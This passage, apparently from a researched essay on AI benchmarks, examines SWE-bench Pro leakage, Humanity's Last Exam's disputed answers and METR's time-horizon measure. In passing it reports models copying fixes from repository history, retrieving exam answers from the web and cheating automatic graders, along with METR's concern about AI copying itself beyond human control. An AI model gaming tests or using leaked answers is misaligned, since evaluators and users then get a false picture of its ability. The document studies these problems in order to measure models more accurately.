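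If 63% of the successes had depended on retrieval, the score should have fallen by about 55 points, but it fell by only 14. Opus 4.8 could apparently have solved most of those tasks without retrieval, and used it because it was available and quicker. Anthropic's own figure for the model on Pro, 69.2%, is close to Cursor's sealed result, so this particular leak probably did little to raise the published score.

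It did more damage to comparisons between models. In mid-June 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE, a test from Datacurve, in its index of coding agents because some models had copied fixes from the history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the change lifted OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.5, from 65 points to 76, past Anthropic's agent with Opus 4.8 at 73. Codex had scored only 31 on Pro in that index, but Anthropic's launch table listed GPT-5.5 at 58.6% on the same benchmark.

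Anthropic became more cautious in describing Pro over these months. In April, its system card said the tasks had "no public ground-truth leakage". In June this became "reduced public ground-truth leakage", and the next Fable system card left the phrase out.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in June or early July 2026; Hyrax wrote about it on July 9. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit, which began with an automatic filter that flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running the tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. In total, 200 tasks were judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. Neither review looked closely at the 445 tasks that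 the filter had passed, so some faults may remain uncounted.

### Tests that are too strict and tests that are too lenient

The second audit renamed narrow tests "overly strict tests" and wide tests "underspecified prompts". It also found misleading prompts, such as one described by The Decoder that asks for a single space in some text while the hidden test expects two. All three faults make correct solutions fail, so they push scores below models' real ability. The fourth category, low-coverage tests, can inflate scores because a model can pass with incomplete work. The engineers considered low coverage the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%.

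Together, the two errors can produce a believable overall score from many wrong verdicts. Take a benchmark of 100 tasks in which 25 fail every honest solution, 5 pass any attempt and 70 are sound. A model that can do 60% of such work scores 47, and one that can do 90% scores 68. Both scores are too low, and the gap between the models has shrunk from 30 points to 21. If the weaker model has memorized what the 25 unfair tests expect, it scores 72 and overtakes the stronger model.

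Some of Pro's broken tasks have lenient tests that make them easier to pass than they should be, so the share of broken tasks does not translate directly into a ceiling. Hyrax puts the limit at about 70% by subtracting all the broken tasks. Subtracting only those with other faults gives about 75% on the engineers' figures and 77% on the agents', though these ceilings are approximate because reviewers often found several faults in one task. Mythos 5 was already above them with 80.3%, and Anthropic later reported 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.1. Mythos Preview was about level with the higher one at 77.8%. The essay *How good is Mythos?* found Mythos Preview roughly three months ahead of the general trend on Pro but only a month or two ahead on many other good benchmarks, and it raised memorisation as a possible reason.

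OpenAI did not name a successor to Pro. It called for benchmarks that experienced programmers write specifically to test models, because pull requests come out of long conversations between colleagues and rarely make self-contained exercises. DeepSWE is one such benchmark, with 113 tasks written from scratch. This avoids leaked answers, but some of its tests are still too strict. Anthropic reviewed Fable 5.1's failures on DeepSWE and found that some were valid solutions, at times more careful than the task required, that did not match the single reference solution on which the hidden tests were based.

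Anthropic stopped reporting Verified in the Fable 5.1 system card but kept Pro, which OpenAI had already disowned. In its July launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic based its written case for the model's coding on two newer tests, Frontier-Bench and CursorBench. By the autumn, Pro was gone from the headline results. The results table in *Claude Fable 5.2* has two coding rows, FrontierCode 2.0 at 49.1% and FrontierSWE v2 at 69.9%, and no version of SWE-bench.

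## Humanity's Last Exam as a launch score, 2025 to 2026

The results table for Claude Fable 5.2 still includes Humanity's Last Exam, on which the model scored 74.2%. The exam is a set of 2,500 hard academic questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI first released in January 2025. Scale AI announced then that the leading models answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has said that a conversation with Elon Musk gave him the idea for the exam. Musk thought existing tests such as MMLU were too easy, and models were scoring above 90% on MMLU. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) was meant to give scientists and policymakers a shared reference point for discussing AI progress, its possible risks and how to govern it.

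The exam is only indirectly related to safety. It covers expert knowledge and reasoning in dozens of subjects, and mathematics makes up 45% of the text-only questions, according to *ReThinker* (2026). The organisers asked contributors not to send questions about weapons and set no score at which a model would count as dangerous. Scale Labs cautions on the official results page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, that even a high score would not show that a model could do research on its own.

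### How the organisers chose the questions

Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone who got a question into the exam could also become a co-author of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people took part, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees.

Several leading models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, attempted each question before any reviewer saw it. A question with a short exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. Models can guess on multiple-choice questions, so the organisers allowed correct answers up to the rate expected by chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed.

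Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant field then scored these questions and suggested changes. The organisers made the final selection with a second group of experts, published 2,700 questions and kept others private. Over the next few months, they paid people to report errors and removed the faulty questions. They also looked for questions that a model could answer only with a search engine, and removed those that were easy to look up. After adding some replacements from a reserve, they finalised the exam at 2,500 questions in April 2025.

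About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest need a short answer such as a number or a name. For the official results page, OpenAI's o3-mini compares each response with the answer key, so testing a model is quick and cheap.

### What the filter did to early scores

Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the first scores were low partly by design, because the filter removed questions that existing models could answer. The filter also puts the models used in it at a disadvantage to other models. Suppose models A and B were trained on different material. Each can answer 400 of 1,000 submitted questions, but only 200 of those questions are the same. If the organisers screen with A, they keep the 600 questions that A can't answer. A then scores 0% on the finished exam and B scores 33%, although they would have tied on the original 1,000.

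Luck also affects the score. Suppose A has a one-in-ten chance of guessing the answer to any question it doesn't know. During screening, it guesses about 60 of the 600 correctly, and the organisers drop those. A has failed all of the remaining 540, but if it tries them again it will get about 54 right. Its score rises from 0% to 10% without any improvement in the model.

OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% on Humanity's Last Exam even though it had been used to filter the questions, while GPT-4o scored 2.7%. Phan and colleagues warned that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. If a new model beat GPT-4o by 5 points in early 2025, part of its lead might have come from not having been used in the filtering. This effect was probably small after that. The organisers had screened the questions with models from three companies, which left few that similar models from other companies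 could answer.

### Calibration

The exam also measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The model gives a confidence percentage with each answer. The scoring program sorts the answers into groups by confidence and finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers. The calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap. A model that is always 90% confident but right 10% of the time has a calibration error of 80 points.

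GPT-4o had a calibration error of 89 points and o1 had one of 83, so both were usually confident and wrong. The models in second and third place on the Scale Labs page in November 2026 had almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%. But the second-place model had a calibration error of 20, compared with 51 for the third, so someone relying on it would get much better warning of its mistakes. The launch tables for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 give only accuracy.

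### Scores with and without tools

A model tested without tools has to answer from what it learned in training and what it can work out. When tools are allowed, it can usually search the web and run code, so its score also depends on the search engine, how long the developer lets it work and how well it judges what it finds.

OpenAI reported the first big jump in scores in February 2025, less than two weeks after the exam's release. Its deep research agent, which browses the web and runs code, scored 26.6%. Fortune (2025) quoted an investment analyst who already thought the exam might soon be saturated. In March Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro with a score of 18.8%, which Arize's *AI Benchmark Deep Dive* called the leading score, though it led only among models without tools.

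The exam was also prominent in July 2025, when Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* recounts that Musk presented the model as "the smartest AI in the world". xAI reported scores of 25.4% without tools and 38.6% with them. Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several copies of the model in parallel, scored 44.4% with tools. Tools added about 13 points and the extra copies another 6, so comparing Grok 4 Heavy with Gemini 2.5 Pro would greatly overstate the difference between the underlying models.

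In November 2025, Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* cited a score of 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, without tools, as evidence of "PhD-level reasoning". According to Fortune (2025), the previous best was GPT-5 Pro's 31.64%. The Independent reported 41% for Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. Claude Mythos Preview passed 50% without tools in April 2026.

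| Model | Date | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | early 2025 | 2.7% | – |
| o1 | early 2025 | 8.0% | – |
| OpenAI deep research | February 2025 | – | 26.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 18.8% | – |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 25.4% | 38.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 37.5% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | – | 63.6% |
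| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 57.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | – | 74.2% |

A model with web access can also find the exam's answers, because people discuss the questions online. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam. Anthropic also had Claude Opus 4.6 read every transcript for signs that the model had retrieved an answer from such a source, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. Runs without tools avoid this problem, but a model may still have seen the published questions in training.

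Safeguards can also affect the score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 53% in tests by Artificial Analysis despite refusing 9% of the questions.

By autumn 2026 the exam was less prominent in launches. OpenAI included it in Astra's results table, where three Claude models scored 6 to 8 points higher than Astra, but left it out of the post's opening claims. Google DeepMind omitted it from a table of 17 benchmarks for Gemini 4, a year after Google had cited it first as evidence of Gemini 3's reasoning. Google may have had a disappointing score or lost confidence in the test. Anthropic kept the exam in its table for Fable 5.2, which had the highest score of the models listed.

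### Disputed answers

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for scientific research, examined the exam's biology and chemistry questions and concluded from the published literature that about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and released a smaller set of checked questions. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question, and the organisers had not required them to check the answers fully.

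The filter probably made the problem worse. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question passes the filter. If 5% of the 70,000 submissions had a wrong answer key and nearly all of those passed, they would make up about 27% of the 13,000 questions that went to human review.

Phan and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper. Experts in their own audit had disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of the public questions. A further review of biology, chemistry and health questions found a rate of 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count a question as disputed. They argued that FutureHouse's higher figure came partly from using too few reviewers, since one expert may not know of an old paper that settles the question. They also noted that some questions draw on contributors' own laboratory experience, which a literature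 search will not confirm.

The first argument is good. The second explains why FutureHouse might have rejected some correct answers, but it also means outsiders can't check those answers. *ReThinker* puts human experts' average score above 90%, which is hard to reconcile with an audit in which experts disputed 15.4% of the answer key.

The organisers then started HLE-Rolling, a separate version of the exam that they continue to correct. In a September 2026 update, they also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from their private set. Scale Labs describes HLE-Rolling as a test for researchers to move to once models reach the original's "noise ceiling", the point at which errors in the test keep scores from rising further.

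*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger check at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Outside experts judged each question and its answer, several models tried the question eight times, and Alibaba's own experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged and corrected 1,143. Some of these corrections were only to the written explanation, which does not affect a model's score. They classed the other 689 questions as uncertain, often because the experts disagreed or lacked the specialist knowledge to decide.

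Some of the corrections are debatable. In speculative decoding, a second model speeds up a language model by proposing text for it to accept or reject. One question was how often the language model would accept the proposals if both models were the same. The original answer was slightly less than always, because chips can produce small numerical differences between the two. Zhai and colleagues changed this to always, which is correct in theory, though an engineer running the check on real hardware might well prefer the original.

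### How high a score can go

Zhai and colleagues ran eight models on the text-only questions before and after correction, and their main results table covers seven of them. GPT-5.2 improved from 14.4% to 52.5% on the questions whose wording or answer had changed, and from 33.4% to 43.3% overall. The 38-point gain on the changed questions raised the overall score by 10 points, so those questions must make up about 26% of the exam. The same calculation gives the same share for Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 and two Claude models.

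Opus 4.6 matched the original answer key on about 20% of these faulty questions. A model that did the same and answered every other question correctly would score about 79%. The organisers' disagreement rate of 15.4% suggests a ceiling closer to 85%. Both estimates are rough because some of Alibaba's corrections only fixed notation, and a strong model could have answered those questions anyway. Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, not far below the lower estimate, so later models have little room to raise their scores on the original exam.

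A score well above these ceilings would be stronger evidence of leaked answers than a similar score on GPQA, because most questions in Humanity's Last Exam aren't multiple-choice and a model is unlikely to arrive at a particular wrong number by chance.

Despite its errors, the exam could still be used to compare models in February 2026. All seven models in the table scored higher after the corrections, and their order did not change. The corrections also reduced calibration error. GPT-5.2's fell from 63 points to 28 on the corrected questions, so some of its apparent overconfidence came from correct answers that the original key had marked wrong.

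Correcting the faulty questions did change the size of the gaps between models. Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.5 on these questions by 5.8 points with the original wording and answers, but by only 2 points after correction. Opus 4.6 may have seen more of the published answers, but the group has only about 560 questions, so the difference could also be due to chance.

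## How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability in terms of a skilled person's working time. This unit is more familiar than a percentage on Humanity's Last Exam, which means little to anyone who doesn't know how hard the questions are.

METR assesses the risks of AI models as well as their abilities. Anthropic let METR study confidential evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, partly to help with such risk assessments. They were concerned about AI that could develop weapons of mass destruction on its own, or copy itself and adapt outside human control. Both would take long chains of actions, and short test questions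 reveal little about whether a model can complete such a chain.

Kwa and colleagues also thought the available benchmarks were a poor basis for developers' safety frameworks. Filters like the one used to choose questions for Humanity's Last Exam biased comparisons between models and people. Benchmarks saturated so quickly that no single one could be used to compare GPT-2, from 2019, with a model from 2025.

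### Tasks and human times

The first version of the test had 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest 66 are single steps in a programmer's work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files. Another 97 come from HCAST, a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take a person one minute to 30 hours. David Rein, who had led the work on GPQA, managed HCAST's development. One HCAST task, which takes a person 56 minutes, is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. The last seven tasks are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, and METR counts each as eight hours long. METR keeps most of its tasks private so that models cannot train on them.

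METR measured how long the tasks take by timing skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. On the longer tasks, they worked in the same computing environment as the models and earned bonuses for success and speed. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it limits the influence of one very slow attempt and because it predicted the models' success better. They used researchers' estimates for 21 tasks that had no usable human times.

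Only about half of the human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, and METR excluded the failures when it calculated task lengths. Many people seemed to fail for reasons irrelevant to a model's performance. Some lacked the right expertise, and others gave up early because the payment scheme made it more profitable to move on. But if many people fail a task, the average time of the successful attempts probably understates its length. METR may therefore have underestimated the difficulty of its long tasks, which would make the models' measured horizons too short.

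### Fitting the curve

Each model attempts each task about eight times, using a scaffold that METR developed on other tasks. METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, success means reaching a threshold based on human performance. Reviewers look for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the automatic grader without doing the work.

Models succeed less often on longer tasks. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each model's results:

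p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *p* is the predicted probability of success and *t* is the length of the task in human time. The fitting procedure finds *h* and *b*, which differ from model to model. The 50% time horizon is *h*, because when *t* equals *h*, the logarithms cancel and *p* is one half. The slope, *b*, sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer, with each doubling of task length multiplying the odds of success by exp(−*b*). Closely related tasks form families, and METR gives each task in a family of *n* tasks a weight of 1/√*n* so that large families do not dominate the result.

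For example, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page that METR updates, gives OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) a 50% horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, cites METR's 80% horizon for the same model as 25 minutes. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so *b* times log₂(137/25) must equal the natural logarithm of 4. This gives 2.45*b* = 1.39, so the slope *b* is about 0.57.

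An eight-hour task lasts 480 minutes, which is 1.81 doublings above GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes. The formula gives 1/(1 + exp(0.57 × 1.81)), or about 26%, so METR's curve predicts that GPT-5 would complete about a quarter of eight-hour tasks. For one-hour tasks the prediction is 66%, so about a third of attempts would fail, even though these tasks are well inside the horizon.

These percentages are averages over many tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), found the same pattern across 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. When a model attempted a task several times, every attempt had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% they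 would have expected if task length alone determined the chance of success. The time a task takes people evidently leaves out much of what makes it hard for a particular model.

The formula can also produce horizons for success rates that METR cannot test, such as a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-5. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If faulty tasks capped every model's success rate at 98%, all of their 99% horizons would be zero. The audits of SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam suggest that keeping faults that rare would be hard.

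### The seven-month doubling

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of 12 leading models against their release dates. Horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. The points lie close to a straight line when horizons are plotted on a logarithmic scale, so horizons grew exponentially. They doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate.

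METR's tasks are less messy than most jobs, so Kwa and colleagues checked whether progress was slower on the messier ones. They scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" features, such as an environment that keeps changing or a mistake the model can't undo. Each extra feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, after allowing for task length. But success rates improved about as quickly on the messier tasks as on the others. This result may not hold for work such as writing a good research paper, which the researchers thought would have at least nine of the features, because no task they tested had more than eight.

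METR also applied the method to SWE-bench Verified and found a much shorter doubling time of around 70 days. The human times probably explain much of the difference, because they were reviewers' estimates of how long a programmer familiar with the code would need. Four tasks that reviewers had put at under 15 minutes took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. If the estimates for easy tasks are too short, the measured horizons of weaker models that can solve only those tasks are also too short, and progress looks faster than it was.

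In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or a model could easily cheat the grader. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the times for the rest.

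The new tasks changed the measured horizons of the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. If GPT-5's slope stayed the same, its predicted success rate on an eight-hour task rose from 26% to 34%. The long-run doubling time was 196 days, the same as METR's most recent figure with the old tasks, although both calculations used the same data for the oldest models. For models released since 2023, the doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131.

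### What the number does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a human, not how long a model can work unattended. METR reports that models are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. Repeating a task does not make it longer. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

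The comparison is also with people who are new to the project. Kwa and colleagues tested this with problems from one of METR's code repositories, where contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. Adding simple comments to ten files took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half, and three models never fully succeeded in about 30 attempts. The models' results on these problems fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A model with a two-hour horizon may therefore fail at jobs that take an experienced employee far less time.

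Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. In a note for METR, Kwa puts them 40 to 100 times lower for using a computer by sight than for software, partly because models perceive images poorly. In some domains, human time may predict difficulty poorly. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming job, which should reflect the hours it takes, did not correlate with models' success on it, and Kwa says he doesn't know why.

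He also warns against treating the horizon as the length of work that people can safely hand over, since some jobs are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Any task with an automatic grader can be used for reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. Developers train heavily on such tasks, so METR's tests may overstate how well models do on work that nobody can grade automatically.

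### How much one model's horizon can move

The estimates became less certain as models approached the limits of the test. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6, a horizon of about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that she did not take the figure literally. METR now warns on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in November that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

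In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its calculations. Its software had included regularisation, a penalty on steep slopes, which made the curves too shallow. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which Alexander Barry then wrote for METR, examines other choices in the method. It concentrates on Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time.

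| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None (after the March correction) | about 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 hours |
| Adjust for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Use private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Use private tasks only and adjust for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Oddly, the better record in the second row produces a shorter 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve makes such failures almost impossible, so the fitted curve is shallower, which keeps it higher for long tasks and makes it cross 50% later. The test has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so there are no results in that range to pull the curve back down. Removing the easy failures makes the curve steeper, which shortens the 50% horizon but almost doubles the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

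The adjustment for errors addresses a version of regressional Goodhart. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. METR has therefore probably overestimated the length of many of the tasks it recorded as longest, which inflates the horizons of models that can do them. He stressed that the size of this effect was very uncertain.

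When Barry left out the 15% of tasks that METR had published, most models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. This could be a sign of contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. Nearly all of Opus 4.6's advantage over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from RE-Bench's optimisation problems, and it was good at similar problems elsewhere. Barry thought the drop mainly showed how much a handful of tasks can affect the result, which seems likelier to me too.

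Other corrections raise horizons. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for the failed human attempts that METR had ignored, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. If the human times were systematically off by as much as one person typically differs from another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

### Why the trend is sturdier

These errors matter less for the trend because they tend to affect all the models together. If METR chooses tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon is too long, and the line on the chart moves up without getting much steeper. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but he could not test one possible bias. If METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger professionals, it would have underestimated the lengths of those tasks more than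 the others, and the doubling time would be wrong too.

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a spline, a flexible curve fitted to the data and shared by all the models. One version also used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-takers' ability together from right and wrong answers.

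One analysis found that difficulty hardly increases as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, but rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Accounting for this mostly changes the estimates for models from around the time of GPT-4, some of which now fall outside METR's confidence intervals. The old and new curves are almost the same for the strongest models.

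The new curves predicted results on unseen task families better on all 12 of the study's measures, although the gains for most individual models were too small to be certain. Nguyen and Fithian also gave each model an ability score that did not depend on converting difficulty into minutes. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched METR's original horizons. METR's chart may therefore show growth in ability more reliably than it shows the length of task each model can do.

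*How to game the METR plot*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that the logistic formula almost guarantees a straight line. A commenter replies that many other curves produce the same exponential trend. Nguyen and Fithian give another reason to doubt the objection: release dates play no part in the fitting. If models had stopped improving for a year, the line would have flattened. The essay's more serious point is that METR tests the kind of work developers are trying hardest to improve. The trend could be real for software but overstate progress elsewhere.

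The past trend is also consistent with different futures. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss fitted four models of progress to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. All four fitted the past equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR's estimate of the doubling time also depends on the starting date. It is 196 days for AI models since 2019 and 89 days for those since 2024.

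An error in the doubling time changes a forecast far more than an error in one model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues calculated this for OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. A horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, is about eight doublings away, which takes 4.8 years if each takes 218 days. If o1's true horizon was half as long, that would delay the forecast date by one doubling, or about seven months, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

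The error in each horizon matters a great deal when comparing two models. In METR's original estimates, GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes (95% interval 68 to 281), and Grok 4, released a month earlier, had one of 109 minutes (48 to 235). The two models' errors partly cancel, so the comparison is somewhat more reliable than those intervals suggest, but Kwa still sees little sense in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

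## The time horizon as a public yardstick, 2025 to 2026

Kwa's advice not to care about small differences between models had little effect on how the public read METR's graph. By early 2026, forecasters, journalists and investors were treating each new point on the graph as news. *Against the METR graph*, Witkin's widely circulated critique from January 2026, quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the graph "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal".

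### How the graph spread

Forecasters used the time horizon most heavily. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's test the best one available for "extrapolating to very capable AIs". In its scenario, horizons grew faster than exponentially, so each METR result became a test of the forecast. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes when its result came out in August 2025, and a commenter on tdo's post noted that the scenario's curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of that year.

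Other forecasters revised their forecasts in both directions within months. Ryan Greenblatt had thought that very fast progress might bring 50% horizons to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours, and he concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that progress was about 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. Cotra, by contrast, underestimated progress. On January 14, 2026, she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and by March she had raised her forecast to more than 100 hours.

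Press coverage peaked around the same time. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the tech world as "hanging on the latest update to one graph". In April, The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), reprinted from *The New York Times*, called the chart an obsession of Wall Street investors and said that describing it as "holding up the global stock market" was perhaps only a slight exaggeration.

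The evidence that the METR chart influenced investment is weak. The Star names no investment that depended on the chart, and *How to game the METR plot* offers only a suspicion, based on anecdotes, that it influenced major investment decisions. Companies had many other reasons to buy chips. The chart also reached governments. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, notes that the International AI Safety Report relies on it.

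The journalist Derek Thompson proposed an update to Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a meme "gains in popularity what it forfeits in precision". His own article illustrates the problem by stating that Anthropic's latest model could complete tasks that take people more than 14 hours. That was METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6, which METR corrected to about 12 hours in March. Both figures refer to tasks the model would fail half the time.

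### What developers said about it

The Star reports that OpenAI and Anthropic "fought to outdo one another's time-horizon scores", but cites no launch post in which either company advertised one. The scores became headline figures mostly because people outside the companies publicized them.

METR's timetable helps explain this. An evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, and METR publishes a horizon only after the model is public and METR is confident in its estimate. It had GPT-5's horizon ready in the month of launch, but Claude Opus 4.5 came out on November 24, 2025, and METR added it on December 19. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February 2026, and METR added it on April 15. In May, METR still had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Developers therefore often have no METR horizon to quote on launch day, but they can run GPQA or SWE-bench themselves as early as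 they like.

Developers adopted the unit. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition resembles a time horizon of a few days but doesn't include a success rate, so a system that completes one such task in ten would arguably meet it.

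### What people took the number to mean

The most common mistake is to read a horizon as the time a model can work unattended. The Star makes this mistake in passing when it introduces METR's measure as a way to find out how long AI agents "could work before getting stuck", though it then describes the method correctly. METR rejects this reading at the start of its FAQ.

Others read the horizon as a forecast of how many jobs AI will take. Witkin describes a flood of posts on X that cited the graph as evidence that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, partly because most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. Agents scored substantially lower when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

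METR's studies of working programmers also show how loosely the horizon tracks usefulness, since nobody could have predicted their results from the graph. In a randomised trial with AI tools from early 2025, when the best horizon was about an hour, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI, though they believed it had made them 20% faster. In a follow-up published in February 2026, when the best horizon was at least five times as long, METR estimated a speed-up of about 20%. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) warns that the true speed-up was probably larger, because some developers avoided the study, or withheld tasks from it, when they expected AI to help a lot.

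Coast FM made a subtler mistake when it reported that AI was "getting twice as good" every seven months. The length of the tasks doubles, but a programmer who can manage a two-day job is not necessarily twice as good as one who can manage a one-day job. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that Opus 4.5 had about twice GPT-5's horizon and three times o3's, while the three models' average scores on the same tasks were 75%, 70% and 66%. Neither comparison is false, though the horizon has the advantage that doubling it means something definite.

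Witkin goes further and thinks the data on human completion times are too poor to support any reading. METR recruited its 140 professionals for HCAST mainly through its staff's contacts and got about three successful attempts per task. It also paid them by the hour, which he argues rewarded slow work. The objection about pay seems weaker than the one about sampling, because METR offered bonuses for success and speed, and people who finished early could presumably start another paid task.

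Witkin does not accept that the trend survives such errors. He argues that specialists might reduce completion times on long tasks much more than on short ones, which would flatten the curve. This is a reasonable worry, and ErnestScribbler's reanalysis could not rule out errors that grow with task length.

### Running out of hard tasks

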